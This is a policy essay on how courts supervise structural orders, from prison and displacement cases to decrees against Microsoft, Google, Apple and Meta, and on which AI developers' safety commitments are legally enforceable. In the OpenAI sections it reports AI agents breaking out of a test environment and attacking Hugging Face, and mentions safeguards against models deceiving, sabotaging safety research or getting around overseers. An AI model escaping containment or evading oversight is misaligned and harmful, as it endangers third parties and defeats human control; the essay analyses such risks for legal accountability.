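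Colombia is one of the most useful comparisons because the same court tried two approaches. In 1998 its Constitutional Court ruled that crowded prisons violated prisoners' rights on a massive scale. It ordered the government to fix the prisons but set up little monitoring of whether it did. The government built more prisons, crowding returned, and in 2013 the court declared the prison system unconstitutional again.

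The court supervised its next large case much more closely. In January 2004, in judgment T-025, it ruled on claims from 1,150 families whom the country's armed conflict had driven from their homes. Millions of other people were in the same position. They were already entitled to help by law, but the government had never budgeted enough to provide it. The judges ordered the government to work out the cost, find the money, and guarantee a minimum level of help in the meantime. They left most of the policy to the government but kept the case open, holding 14 public hearings and issuing 84 further decisions over the next six years.

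Rodríguez-Garavito and Diana Rodríguez Franco studied the results in *Radical Deprivation on Trial* (2015). The government greatly increased its budget for displaced people, began collecting proper data on them, and had to answer to their organisations in public. By about 2010, roughly four-fifths of displaced people had health coverage, and most of their children were in school. But only about one in 20 households had adequate housing, and almost all were still poor.

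Those figures don't show how many people would have had services without the judgment, and foreign donors and campaigners were also putting pressure on the government. There is stronger evidence that the judgment led to changes inside the state, such as the new budget and data, because the court had specifically asked for them and officials had to report on them. Housing was expensive and slow to provide, as it had been in Irene Grootboom's case in South Africa, and repeated hearings did not change that.

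### What the successes have in common

In most of the successful cases, somebody with money or political influence also pressed for the changes the judge wanted. Southern schools risked losing federal funding, prisoners in the 1970s had the support of the NAACP and the Justice Department, and Colombia's displaced people had organisations that kept returning to court. The weaker results for prisons after 1980 are probably the best evidence that outside support matters, because judges could still issue orders but that support had shrunk.

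Continued supervision is another common feature. Colombia's court achieved more when it held hearings, and Goh's result comes from departments with court-appointed monitors. Segregation also rose after judges released school districts from supervision. But prison spending did not fall after supervision ended, perhaps because a state can't easily dismiss the guards it has hired or abandon the cells it has built. Pupil assignments are much easier to reverse. Supervision may therefore need to last longer where the defendant can easily undo the change.

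Successful orders also tended to require things that officials can buy or count, such as staff, school places and budgets. Orders were less successful when they required outcomes that depend on many other people, such as escaping poverty.

Selection makes it hard to measure the effect of these features, just as it does for the orders themselves. A judge may be more willing to supervise closely when the defendant looks likely to cooperate, and campaigners prefer cases they can win. None of these studies compares similar orders with and without a deadline, or with different penalties for missing one, so the evidence for deadlines and penalties still comes from individual cases.

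## Supervised orders against large technology companies

Courts have put too few companies under long supervision for researchers to produce studies like those of schools and prisons. The main examples are a handful of orders against American technology firms. Their products change quickly, so a duty that names a particular feature may become obsolete before the order expires.

### Microsoft: a committee that could read the code

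The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998 for illegally protecting the monopoly of Windows, its operating system for personal computers. A trial judge ordered the company split in two. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had broken the law but set the break-up aside. The Justice Department and some of the states then settled, and Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly entered the judgment on 12 November 2002. The other states went to trial seeking tougher terms but got nearly the same terms as the settlement.

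The judgment was to last five years, or up to seven if Microsoft wilfully and systematically broke it. Microsoft could not punish computer makers for promoting rival software. From August 2002, it also had to offer licences for its communications protocols, the rules by which a Windows computer exchanges data with a server, so that competitors' servers could work with Windows as well as Microsoft's own did.

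A technical committee of three software experts checked Microsoft's compliance. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee and gave it offices, access to staff and documents, and the right to read source code. But the committee's findings could not be used as evidence in court, and its members could not testify. That probably made Microsoft's engineers more open with them, but it also meant the plaintiffs would have to prove any breach by other means.

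Microsoft offered the licences on time, but their technical documentation was incomplete and often wrong, so a competitor could pay for a protocol and still be unable to build a product that used it. The committee's engineers found many of the errors by trying to write working software from the documents. In 2006 Microsoft stopped correcting the documents piecemeal and began rewriting them. It also agreed to extend the protocol duties by two years, to November 2009.

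The rest of the judgment was due to expire in November 2007. Several states asked for five more years, which the Justice Department opposed. In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly extended the judgment to November 2009. She reasoned that its parts were meant to work together and that one of the most important had been missing for over five years. She said the extension wasn't a punishment. The parties later agreed to another extension, and the judgment ended on 12 May 2011, eight and a half years after it began.

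By then competitors had usable documentation, but Windows still ran on most of the world's personal computers, and the strongest challenge to Microsoft came from smartphones and web services. Supporters of the judgment argue that it stopped Microsoft from using Windows to suppress those newcomers. They may be right, but no one can know what would have happened without the judgment.

The American judgment set no daily charge for late documentation, so the main consequence of delay for Microsoft was a longer period of supervision. The European Commission, which had ordered Microsoft to supply similar information, fined it €280.5 million in July 2006, at €1.5 million for each day of non-compliance.

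### Google: six years, with yearly contracts

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome web browser. In September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale and chose rules for Google's conduct instead. He settled the remaining details that December.

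The rules last six years. Google may still pay to be the default, but it can't demand exclusivity, and each default contract is limited to one year. It must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors. A technical committee, with experts in fields such as software, artificial intelligence and data security, helps the plaintiffs enforce the judgment and advises on how Google can share data safely. Members cannot have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before they join, and they cannot work for either for a year after they leave.

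Chatbots became serious rivals to search engines during the case, and Mehta also applied the ban on exclusive deals to Google's Gemini assistant. The one-year limit on contracts is useful when technology changes quickly, because phone makers can reconsider their choice every year without the judge having to predict which search product will be best.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to pause the data-sharing duties in the meantime. The Justice Department and most of the states filed their own appeal in February. If a court pauses a duty during an appeal while the six-year term continues to run, that duty will apply for less time than the judgment specified.

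### Facebook: an assessor that missed the breach

Orders by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are not court orders, although courts can enforce them. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012, after the agency accused it of making public some information it had told users they could keep private. Facebook paid no fine. For 20 years, the order barred the company from misrepresenting its privacy controls and required it to get consent before sharing data more widely than a user's settings allowed. The company also had to hire an outside assessor to examine its privacy programme every two years.

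The assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. Yet Facebook had learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, held data taken from its users. The data came from a quiz app that also collected information about its users' friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

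In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by letting apps collect data about users' friends despite those friends' privacy settings, screening app developers poorly, and misleading people about facial recognition. Facebook settled for $5 billion, roughly 9% of its 2018 revenue. The commissioners approved the deal three to two. The dissenters thought it was too lenient on executives and did not change the company's business model. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020.

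The new order also lasts 20 years. The assessor must now be approved by the FTC and gather evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what managers say. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify compliance and could face penalties if he lies.

These changes seem to have produced more candid reports. In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the new order too, and cited the new assessor's finding of gaps and weaknesses. It proposed to ban Meta from profiting from data about minors. Meta disputed the accusations and challenged the agency in court.

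Pension funds that owned Meta shares separately sued its directors for allegedly ignoring the 2012 order. The parties settled in July 2025, on the second day of trial. LiFO's Greek news report *Έκλεισε εξωδικαστικά η υπόθεση για τις ευθύνες της Meta* cites a source who expected the directors' liability insurance to cover the cost. Such coverage would make personal liability a weaker threat to directors.

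### Apple: formal compliance

The game company Epic sued Apple in 2020 over its App Store rules. Apple took a commission of up to 30% on purchases inside apps and forbade developers to tell customers about cheaper ways to pay. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let developers include links and buttons that led to other payment methods. The permanent injunction was barely a page long and took effect in January 2024, when the appeals ended.

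Apple then allowed the links but charged developers a 27% commission on purchases that customers made within seven days of following one. A developer who also had to pay a card processor would save little or nothing. Apple also restricted the design of the links and showed users a full-screen warning before they left the app. By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use the links.

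Apple had no monitor. Epic complained to the judge, who held hearings and made Apple hand over internal documents. The documents showed that executives had chosen the options that would most discourage links. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in civil contempt, forbade any commission on purchases outside apps, and asked prosecutors to consider criminal charges against Apple and one of its vice-presidents, who she found had lied under oath. Apple changed its US rules within days.

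Apple mainly argued that the injunction had not mentioned commissions. This is a serious argument, since a court must tell the defendant what its order requires. But the injunction was meant to let customers reach other payment methods, and Apple had deliberately made those methods pointless. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding. It also held that a permanent ban on every commission was punitive, and sent the case back so that Apple could seek a reasonable charge.

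A clearer order might have prevented the commission that Apple kept for more than 15 months. A sentence forbidding any fee or design that made outside payment uneconomic would have covered most of what Apple did. A longer list of forbidden tactics might not have helped, because Apple could have invented one that wasn't on the list.

### Meta: the consent decree of August 2026

Gonzalez Rogers also handled the states' case against Meta over Facebook and Instagram. In October 2023 a group of states accused the company of designing the apps to be addictive to children, misleading the public about the dangers, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Four of the states went to trial in Oakland in August 2026. Meta settled in the second week, before Zuckerberg was due to testify, and denied wrongdoing.

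In their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), state attorneys general and Meta asked the judge on 26 August to adopt the deal. The motion names 29 states as plaintiffs and says that the two sides had negotiated for more than two years, with technical experts taking part. The judge had to decide whether the decree was fair, reasonable, lawful and within the general scope of the case. She had managed the litigation for years, but her same-day approval left outsiders little time to object.

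According to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026), the wider settlement covers four dozen states, the District of Columbia and three territories. One of those states, Texas, made a separate agreement. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that each court that enters a consent judgment keeps the power to enforce it.

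Most of the duties last ten years. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes the main ones. By default, users under 18 get two hours a day across both apps, including time on any extra accounts that Meta detects. The apps lock between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either limit. Teenagers can also switch off autoplay and choose a feed that Meta's recommendation system hasn't personalised. Like counts on posts are hidden from them by default.

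Meta must keep the time limit and the night-time block for a first phase of five years. After that, it can drop both measures unless competitors have adopted similar rules, according to the news site News Anyway. Its other duties continue.

#### Age checks

A limit for teenagers has no effect on a 14-year-old whose account gives an adult's birthday, so the decree depends heavily on Meta's ability to estimate age. The law firm Hunton reports that Meta has one year from the settlement's effective date to establish a system for assessing whether users are under 13. The deadline is therefore in late August 2027. Meta must develop and test a model that identifies these children, remove their accounts, and report on the results every year.

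The deadline requires a step and part of an outcome. Meta can have a system running on time that still misses many children, much as Microsoft offered licences on time with documents that nobody could use. Annual totals of removed accounts won't show whether the system works, because a rising total could mean that the model has improved or that more children are signing up. A better test would estimate how many under-13s remain, for instance by checking a random sample of accounts, although verifying the users' ages raises privacy problems.

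#### The auditor and corrective-action plans

Meta and a committee of the participating states choose an independent auditor. JURIST reports that the auditor can see relevant company data, systems and records and can question staff, but has no right to legally privileged material. The auditor reports to the states' committee and publishes summaries. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) adds that the auditor may communicate with the attorneys general. This matters because Facebook's first assessor had worked for the company and learned too little.

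If there is a material gap in compliance, a corrective-action plan comes before any court action, and the auditor reviews the plan. This is sensible for software, where many failures are bugs that engineers can fix in days. But a plan can also take months to write and carry out, which gives a reluctant company time. If the plan fails, the states can go back to court, where a judge can hold Meta in contempt. Parents and teenagers can't enforce the decree themselves, because it creates no private right to sue.

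Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, sees a bigger gap in the agreement, which he told Arab News "allows Meta to define harm". An auditor can confirm that an account locks after two hours without learning whether the teenager saw anything dangerous in that time. But the auditor is also supposed to assess how effective the safety features are, so Béjar's objection may turn out to be too strong, depending largely on what the auditor chooses to measure.

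#### Payments that depend on rivals

Meta will pay the states about $12.2 billion over ten years, or up to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met. The first instalment was due by 26 September 2026, and the rest are due each 15 January from 2027, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Texas's agreement brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

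The guaranteed part averages $1.22 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. It pays for past claims, so it doesn't rise if Meta breaks the decree.

Arab News reports that Meta would owe the conditional sum only if YouTube and TikTok adopted similar protections, including a one-hour daily limit, and together paid as much. If the industry joins, Meta's daily limit for teenagers also drops from two hours to one.

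Meta defends this arrangement by arguing that teenagers who reach a limit on one app open another. The argument is plausible and resembles the appeals court's worry about rival traders in the *Shell* case. But YouTube and TikTok are not parties to the decree and have no obvious reason to accept limits and pay about $5 billion voluntarily. The condition may mainly give the attorneys general a reason to seek similar terms from Meta's rivals, since their states collect billions more from Meta if they succeed. If they fail, Meta may drop the time limit and the night-time block in 2031.

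Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said only Congress could make the protections permanent and apply them to every platform. Florida, which is also suing OpenAI, refused to join the settlement because its attorney general considered the payments far too small. New Mexico, which had already won at trial, also stayed out.

### What New Mexico won at trial

In March 2026 a jury in New Mexico's case against Meta found that the company had misled the public about the safety of its apps, and ordered it to pay $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard three weeks of evidence without a jury on whether the apps were a public nuisance, a legal claim that states have traditionally used against problems such as pollution and blocked roads. On 6 August he ruled that they were. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports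 that he compared the harm to children with smoke from a factory, which spreads beyond the site and becomes everyone's problem.

| | Consent decree with the 29 states | New Mexico order |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years, with a first phase of five for time limits | Five years |
| Time limit for under-18s | Two hours a day by default | 90 hours a month |
| Feed and autoplay | Teenagers can choose a non-personalised feed and turn off autoplay | No changes |
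| Main deadline | Age-check system within one year | None for introducing the safety measures |
| Checking | Independent auditor, with public summaries | Written reports from Meta twice a year |
| Money | About $12.2 billion, possibly $17.1 billion, shared among the settling states | $567 million, on top of the jury's $375 million |

The New Mexico time limit averages three hours a day, compared with two under the decree. Biedscheid also said he could not order changes to Meta's algorithm, autoplay or endlessly scrolling feeds. Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he cited the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. A federal children's privacy law limited the age checks he could require.

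The states that settled got some control over feeds and autoplay because Meta consented to it, just as Texas officials had consented to the details of the *Frew* decree.

Biedscheid's order went further in other ways. It requires Meta to stop its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexual conversations with children in the state and to put warnings on the apps. New Mexico was also awarded much more per resident. Its two awards come to $942 million, or around $440 for each of its 2.1 million people, while the settlement guarantees California about $1.54 billion, or around $39 per resident.

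New Mexico may never collect all of that, because Meta said it would appeal against both awards. The state's attorney general thought the appeal over the August ruling could take "months, if not years". The lack of a deadline makes the delay worse. Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026) also raises doubts about how easily Meta can tell which users are in New Mexico, although the location of an internet connection is a reasonable guide. The state had asked for an independent monitor. Under the reporting duty that Biedscheid imposed, described in Source NM's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026), Meta reports on its own compliance.

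The trial may still have helped the other states. Meta signed the settlement with them 20 days after Biedscheid's ruling showed what a judge was willing to order. The ruling can't fully explain the deal, since negotiations had been going on for two years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, attributed the deal to the evidence emerging in Oakland and to a bill pending in California.

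## Which AI safety commitments a court could enforce today

AI developers have made safety promises in press releases, at summits, in an agreement with a state official and in documents that the law requires them to publish. The table lists the main ones from weakest to strongest legal force.

| Commitment | Who could sue | Where | Remedy | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Nobody on the pledge itself; the FTC or a state attorney general if it deceived consumers | Federal or state court | An order against the deception | July 2023, with no deadline |
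| Seoul commitments | The same | The same | The same | February 2025, for publishing a safety framework |
| White House Accord | The same | The same | The same | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| OpenAI's memorandum with California | California's attorney general | San Francisco Superior Court | Probably an order to perform; no agreed penalty | Late October 2026, for a further director |
| California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | California state court | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
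| New York's RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | New York state court | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, which acts by its own decision | EU courts can review the decision | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

### Pledges

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had made eight voluntary commitments. They promised, for example, to have outsiders test their models before release and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) from theft. Nine more companies joined over the next year. Nobody gave the companies anything in return, so a contract claim would fail.

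In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows why a court would have had trouble enforcing most of the promises, which gave an outsider nothing to check.

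The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more precise. Sixteen companies initially agreed to publish a frontier safety framework before a summit in Paris in February 2025. In this document, a developer explains how it will assess and limit the severe risks of its most capable models. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft in time for the summit, promised a revised version within three months and missed that deadline too. A judge could have established the breach quickly, but nobody had the right to ask a court for a ruling.

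On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed the White House Accord on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles under which the companies voluntarily accept "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that it also covers an external auditor and a board committee. The president's signature doesn't make the accord law, because Congress has not given anyone the power to enforce it. The same is true of the promises Anthropic and OpenAI made that month to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

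Deception law is the most realistic way to bring any of these pledges before a court, for example if a company falsely told customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls. The Federal Trade Commission has begun to look at this area. On 14 October 2026, it served OpenAI and Anthropic with legal demands for records of their safety incidents and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI.

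### OpenAI's memorandum with California

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made firmer commitments when it wanted to restructure its business. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which later controlled a business, so it had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. Its original plan would have removed the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit still controls.

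In a *Memorandum of Understanding* dated 27 October 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI accepted a list of conditions in return. Because of that exchange, the memorandum looks much more like a contract than any of the public pledges do.

Its most important safety provision concerns the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. Under clause 11, the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or halt the model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Clause 9 requires a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation that gives the committee an effective right to approve the corporation's safety and security decisions. Neither clause requires the committee to use these powers. A court could order OpenAI to restore them if the company took them away, but it is much less likely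 that a court could order the committee to stop a particular model.

Other clauses have dates or time limits, which makes them easier to enforce:

- Within one year of the restructuring, at least one director besides the committee's chair must serve only on the nonprofit's board (clause 14).
- The corporation must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward its mission (clause 17).
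- The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's special voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of California (clause 19).

The notice period gives Bonta time to go to court but no power to veto the proposal. It doesn't start until the notice contains all the material facts, and he can hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. Clause 12, a promise to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others, is so vague that almost any measure would satisfy it.

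Clause 24 sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, and both sides accept that court's jurisdiction. But the memorandum is an agreement that no judge has adopted as an order, so enforcing it would take a new lawsuit, as with the settlement in *Kokkonen*. It sets no penalties and provides for no monitor. Bonta would have a decent argument for an order to perform instead of damages, since the harm from a missing director or a late report is hard to price.

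The agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone. The public almost certainly can't enforce it, because clause 23 limits its terms to the parties. Delaware's attorney general obtained similar commitments and could act on them separately.

### What OpenAI has done under the memorandum

OpenAI met the one-year deadline for the extra director about seven weeks early. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once worked there, joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026 and also joined the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, figures he described as subjective.

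California's wording of this deadline could have caused trouble. It refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which, read strictly, might have required someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025 to leave the corporation's board. Delaware's version requires only two nonprofit-only directors, including the committee's chair, and Christiano's appointment clearly meets that requirement. Even the critics accept that his appointment was enough for California. The *OpenAI Report Card* instead criticizes the fact that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards, which is not a breach.

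The safety committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. His testimony became public only because Musk had sued OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, quotes the testimony in a clause-by-clause review of 20 commitments.

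That review dates from early September, before Christiano's appointment, and it shows how little an outsider can establish. It rated five commitments as kept and eight as "presumed" kept, usually because there was no public sign of a breach. It rated three as potentially breached, one as partly kept and one as uncertain, and two were not yet due. The review isn't a neutral audit, because Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote it, also represents four nonprofits that sued OpenAI and other developers in November. But it credited OpenAI where it found evidence of compliance.

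The coalition's main concern is whether the committee can do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right or explained which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions.

These gaps have mattered more since July 2026, when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement, broke out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The public does not know whether anyone told the committee. The coalition also doubts that the corporation's directors gave safety the priority required by clause 8, which allows them to consider only the mission, not shareholders'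 profits, in safety and security matters. A court would struggle to enforce this clause because someone would have to prove what the directors had in mind.

The first annual report had not appeared when the coalition wrote. The coalition expected it around the anniversary of the restructuring in late October, but clause 17 sets no starting date, so OpenAI could dispute when a report is late. The clause also requires no specific contents beyond progress toward the mission. The coalition wants OpenAI to explain when the committee has intervened and what resources it has, but the memorandum does not oblige the company to do so.

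### California's SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, the California statute SB 53 has made some of what developers write about safety legally binding. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains that its heaviest obligations fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

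Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The company must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures somebody, although some deceptive behaviour by a model also counts. The company might therefore not have to report an attack on another company's computers.

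California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* makes a large developer liable for a penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false or misleading statement that the statute prohibits, fails to report an incident or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general may sue to recover it. Employees have separate protection against retaliation for reporting risks, and those who sue successfully can recover their lawyers' fees.

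The provision leaves open how to count violations. If a developer runs a model for 90 days without a safeguard that its framework requires, a court might find one violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million, or 90 violations, with penalties of up to $90 million in total. A $1 million penalty would hardly affect a company of this size, which could lose far more by delaying a major model for a week. Washington State's daily fines had the same weakness.

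Section 22757.15 also provides for penalties but not injunctions. To get an order that changes what a developer does, the attorney general would probably turn to California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets a court order a company to stop them. Violating SB 53 would plausibly count as an unlawful practice.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

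OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI released it without them.

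*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous". The company argued that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It believed the model lacked that ability but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

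OpenAI's reading may be defensible, but the company published its clarification in the safety report released with the model, when it could have amended the framework beforehand. If developers can settle ambiguities in their own favour on the day of release, the duty to follow a framework does little to constrain them. Judges may read unclear wording against the party that wrote it in a contract dispute, but they are usually more reluctant to do so when asked to impose a penalty.

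The Midas Project could not sue for the penalty, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation in September 2026, but it concerned the Hugging Face attack. At the end of that month, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks.

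OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information. Bonta's office later complained that the company had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53.

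### Developers can rewrite their own rules

SB 53 requires a developer to follow a framework that the developer wrote and can change. A stricter framework gives the developer more ways to break the law, so developers have a reason to promise less. In the Utah case, Justice Scalia similarly predicted that a federal agency would write vaguer plans if courts enforced them.

OpenAI now has two frameworks. In May 2026, three months after the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and with the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The older Preparedness Framework remains in effect as company policy. Not For Private Gain compared them and found the new one weaker in several respects:

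- The Preparedness Framework includes a commitment to stop further development once a model reaches a "critical" level of capability in certain fields. The newer document omits it.
- Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with outside parties to evaluate models and test safeguards. Under the newer one, it "may solicit and obtain input".
- The Preparedness Framework applies to models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one mostly covers models that it has released.

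The last difference could matter a great deal, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. The timing doesn't prove that the complaint prompted the new document, since OpenAI also had to meet European rules. But the new document makes a penalty for breaking the stricter promises less likely.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), SB 53 requires a framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around its overseers. A framework that ignored internal models altogether would be unlawful. But the statute mostly lists subjects to cover rather than setting standards, so a developer can usually comply with a weak commitment on each subject.

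Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also separates the two kinds of promise, with a compliance document for SB 53 and a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

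Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could leave the field to less careful ones and make the world less safe. This concern is reasonable and resembles Meta's argument about rival apps. Frameworks also need to change as researchers learn more, and a law that froze them might lock in bad tests along with good promises. However, a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, and the revised policy allows Anthropic to continue in that situation.

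The law places few limits on these revisions. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its SB 53 framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no one has to approve the change, and DLA Piper points out that the statute doesn't define "material". The attorney general can still seek a penalty for a breach that happened before the change, so a developer that wants to relax a commitment has reason to do so before releasing the model that would break it.

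According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI wrote to California's governor after the Hugging Face attack to support stronger rules under SB 53, including shutdown controls and independent audits.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's model of requiring developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows a penalty of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. The act is not enforceable until 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier AI measure, SB 315.

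The EU AI Act depends less on developers' voluntary promises. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to such things as public health and safety. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft and tampering. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

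Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to take measures against that risk. It can also make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before doing any of this, the Commission's AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during those talks, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

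Of the laws in the table, this one offers the closest equivalent to a consent decree. The company can propose measures that suit its own technology, but once the Commission adopts them, the company can't withdraw them on its own, as it could a policy on its website. Because the decision comes from a regulator rather than a judge, violating it is not contempt of court, and outsiders can't enforce it as parties to a decree could.

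The penalties also have a gap. Article 101, which lists the conduct that can lead to a fine, covers failure to take measures the Commission has requested under Article 93, but does not expressly mention commitments the Commission has made binding. The Commission could argue that breaking such a commitment also breaks the underlying duty to reduce systemic risk, but a company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros would probably make the Commission prove that in the EU's courts.

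## Court orders sought against AI developers

Most requests for orders against AI developers were still undecided in early December 2026. They included the most ambitious, Florida's attempt to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval. The orders judges had granted were much narrower, covering, for example, one person's account or one kind of image.

### The test for a preliminary injunction

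A lawsuit can take years, so a claimant may ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the case. (Florida calls it a temporary injunction.) Because the judge hasn't yet heard all the evidence, the claimant has to meet a demanding test. In federal courts it comes from the Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), and it has four parts:

1. The claimant will probably win the case.
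2. Without the order, the claimant will probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't put right later.
3. The order's benefits to the claimant outweigh its burden on the defendant.
4. The order is in the public interest.

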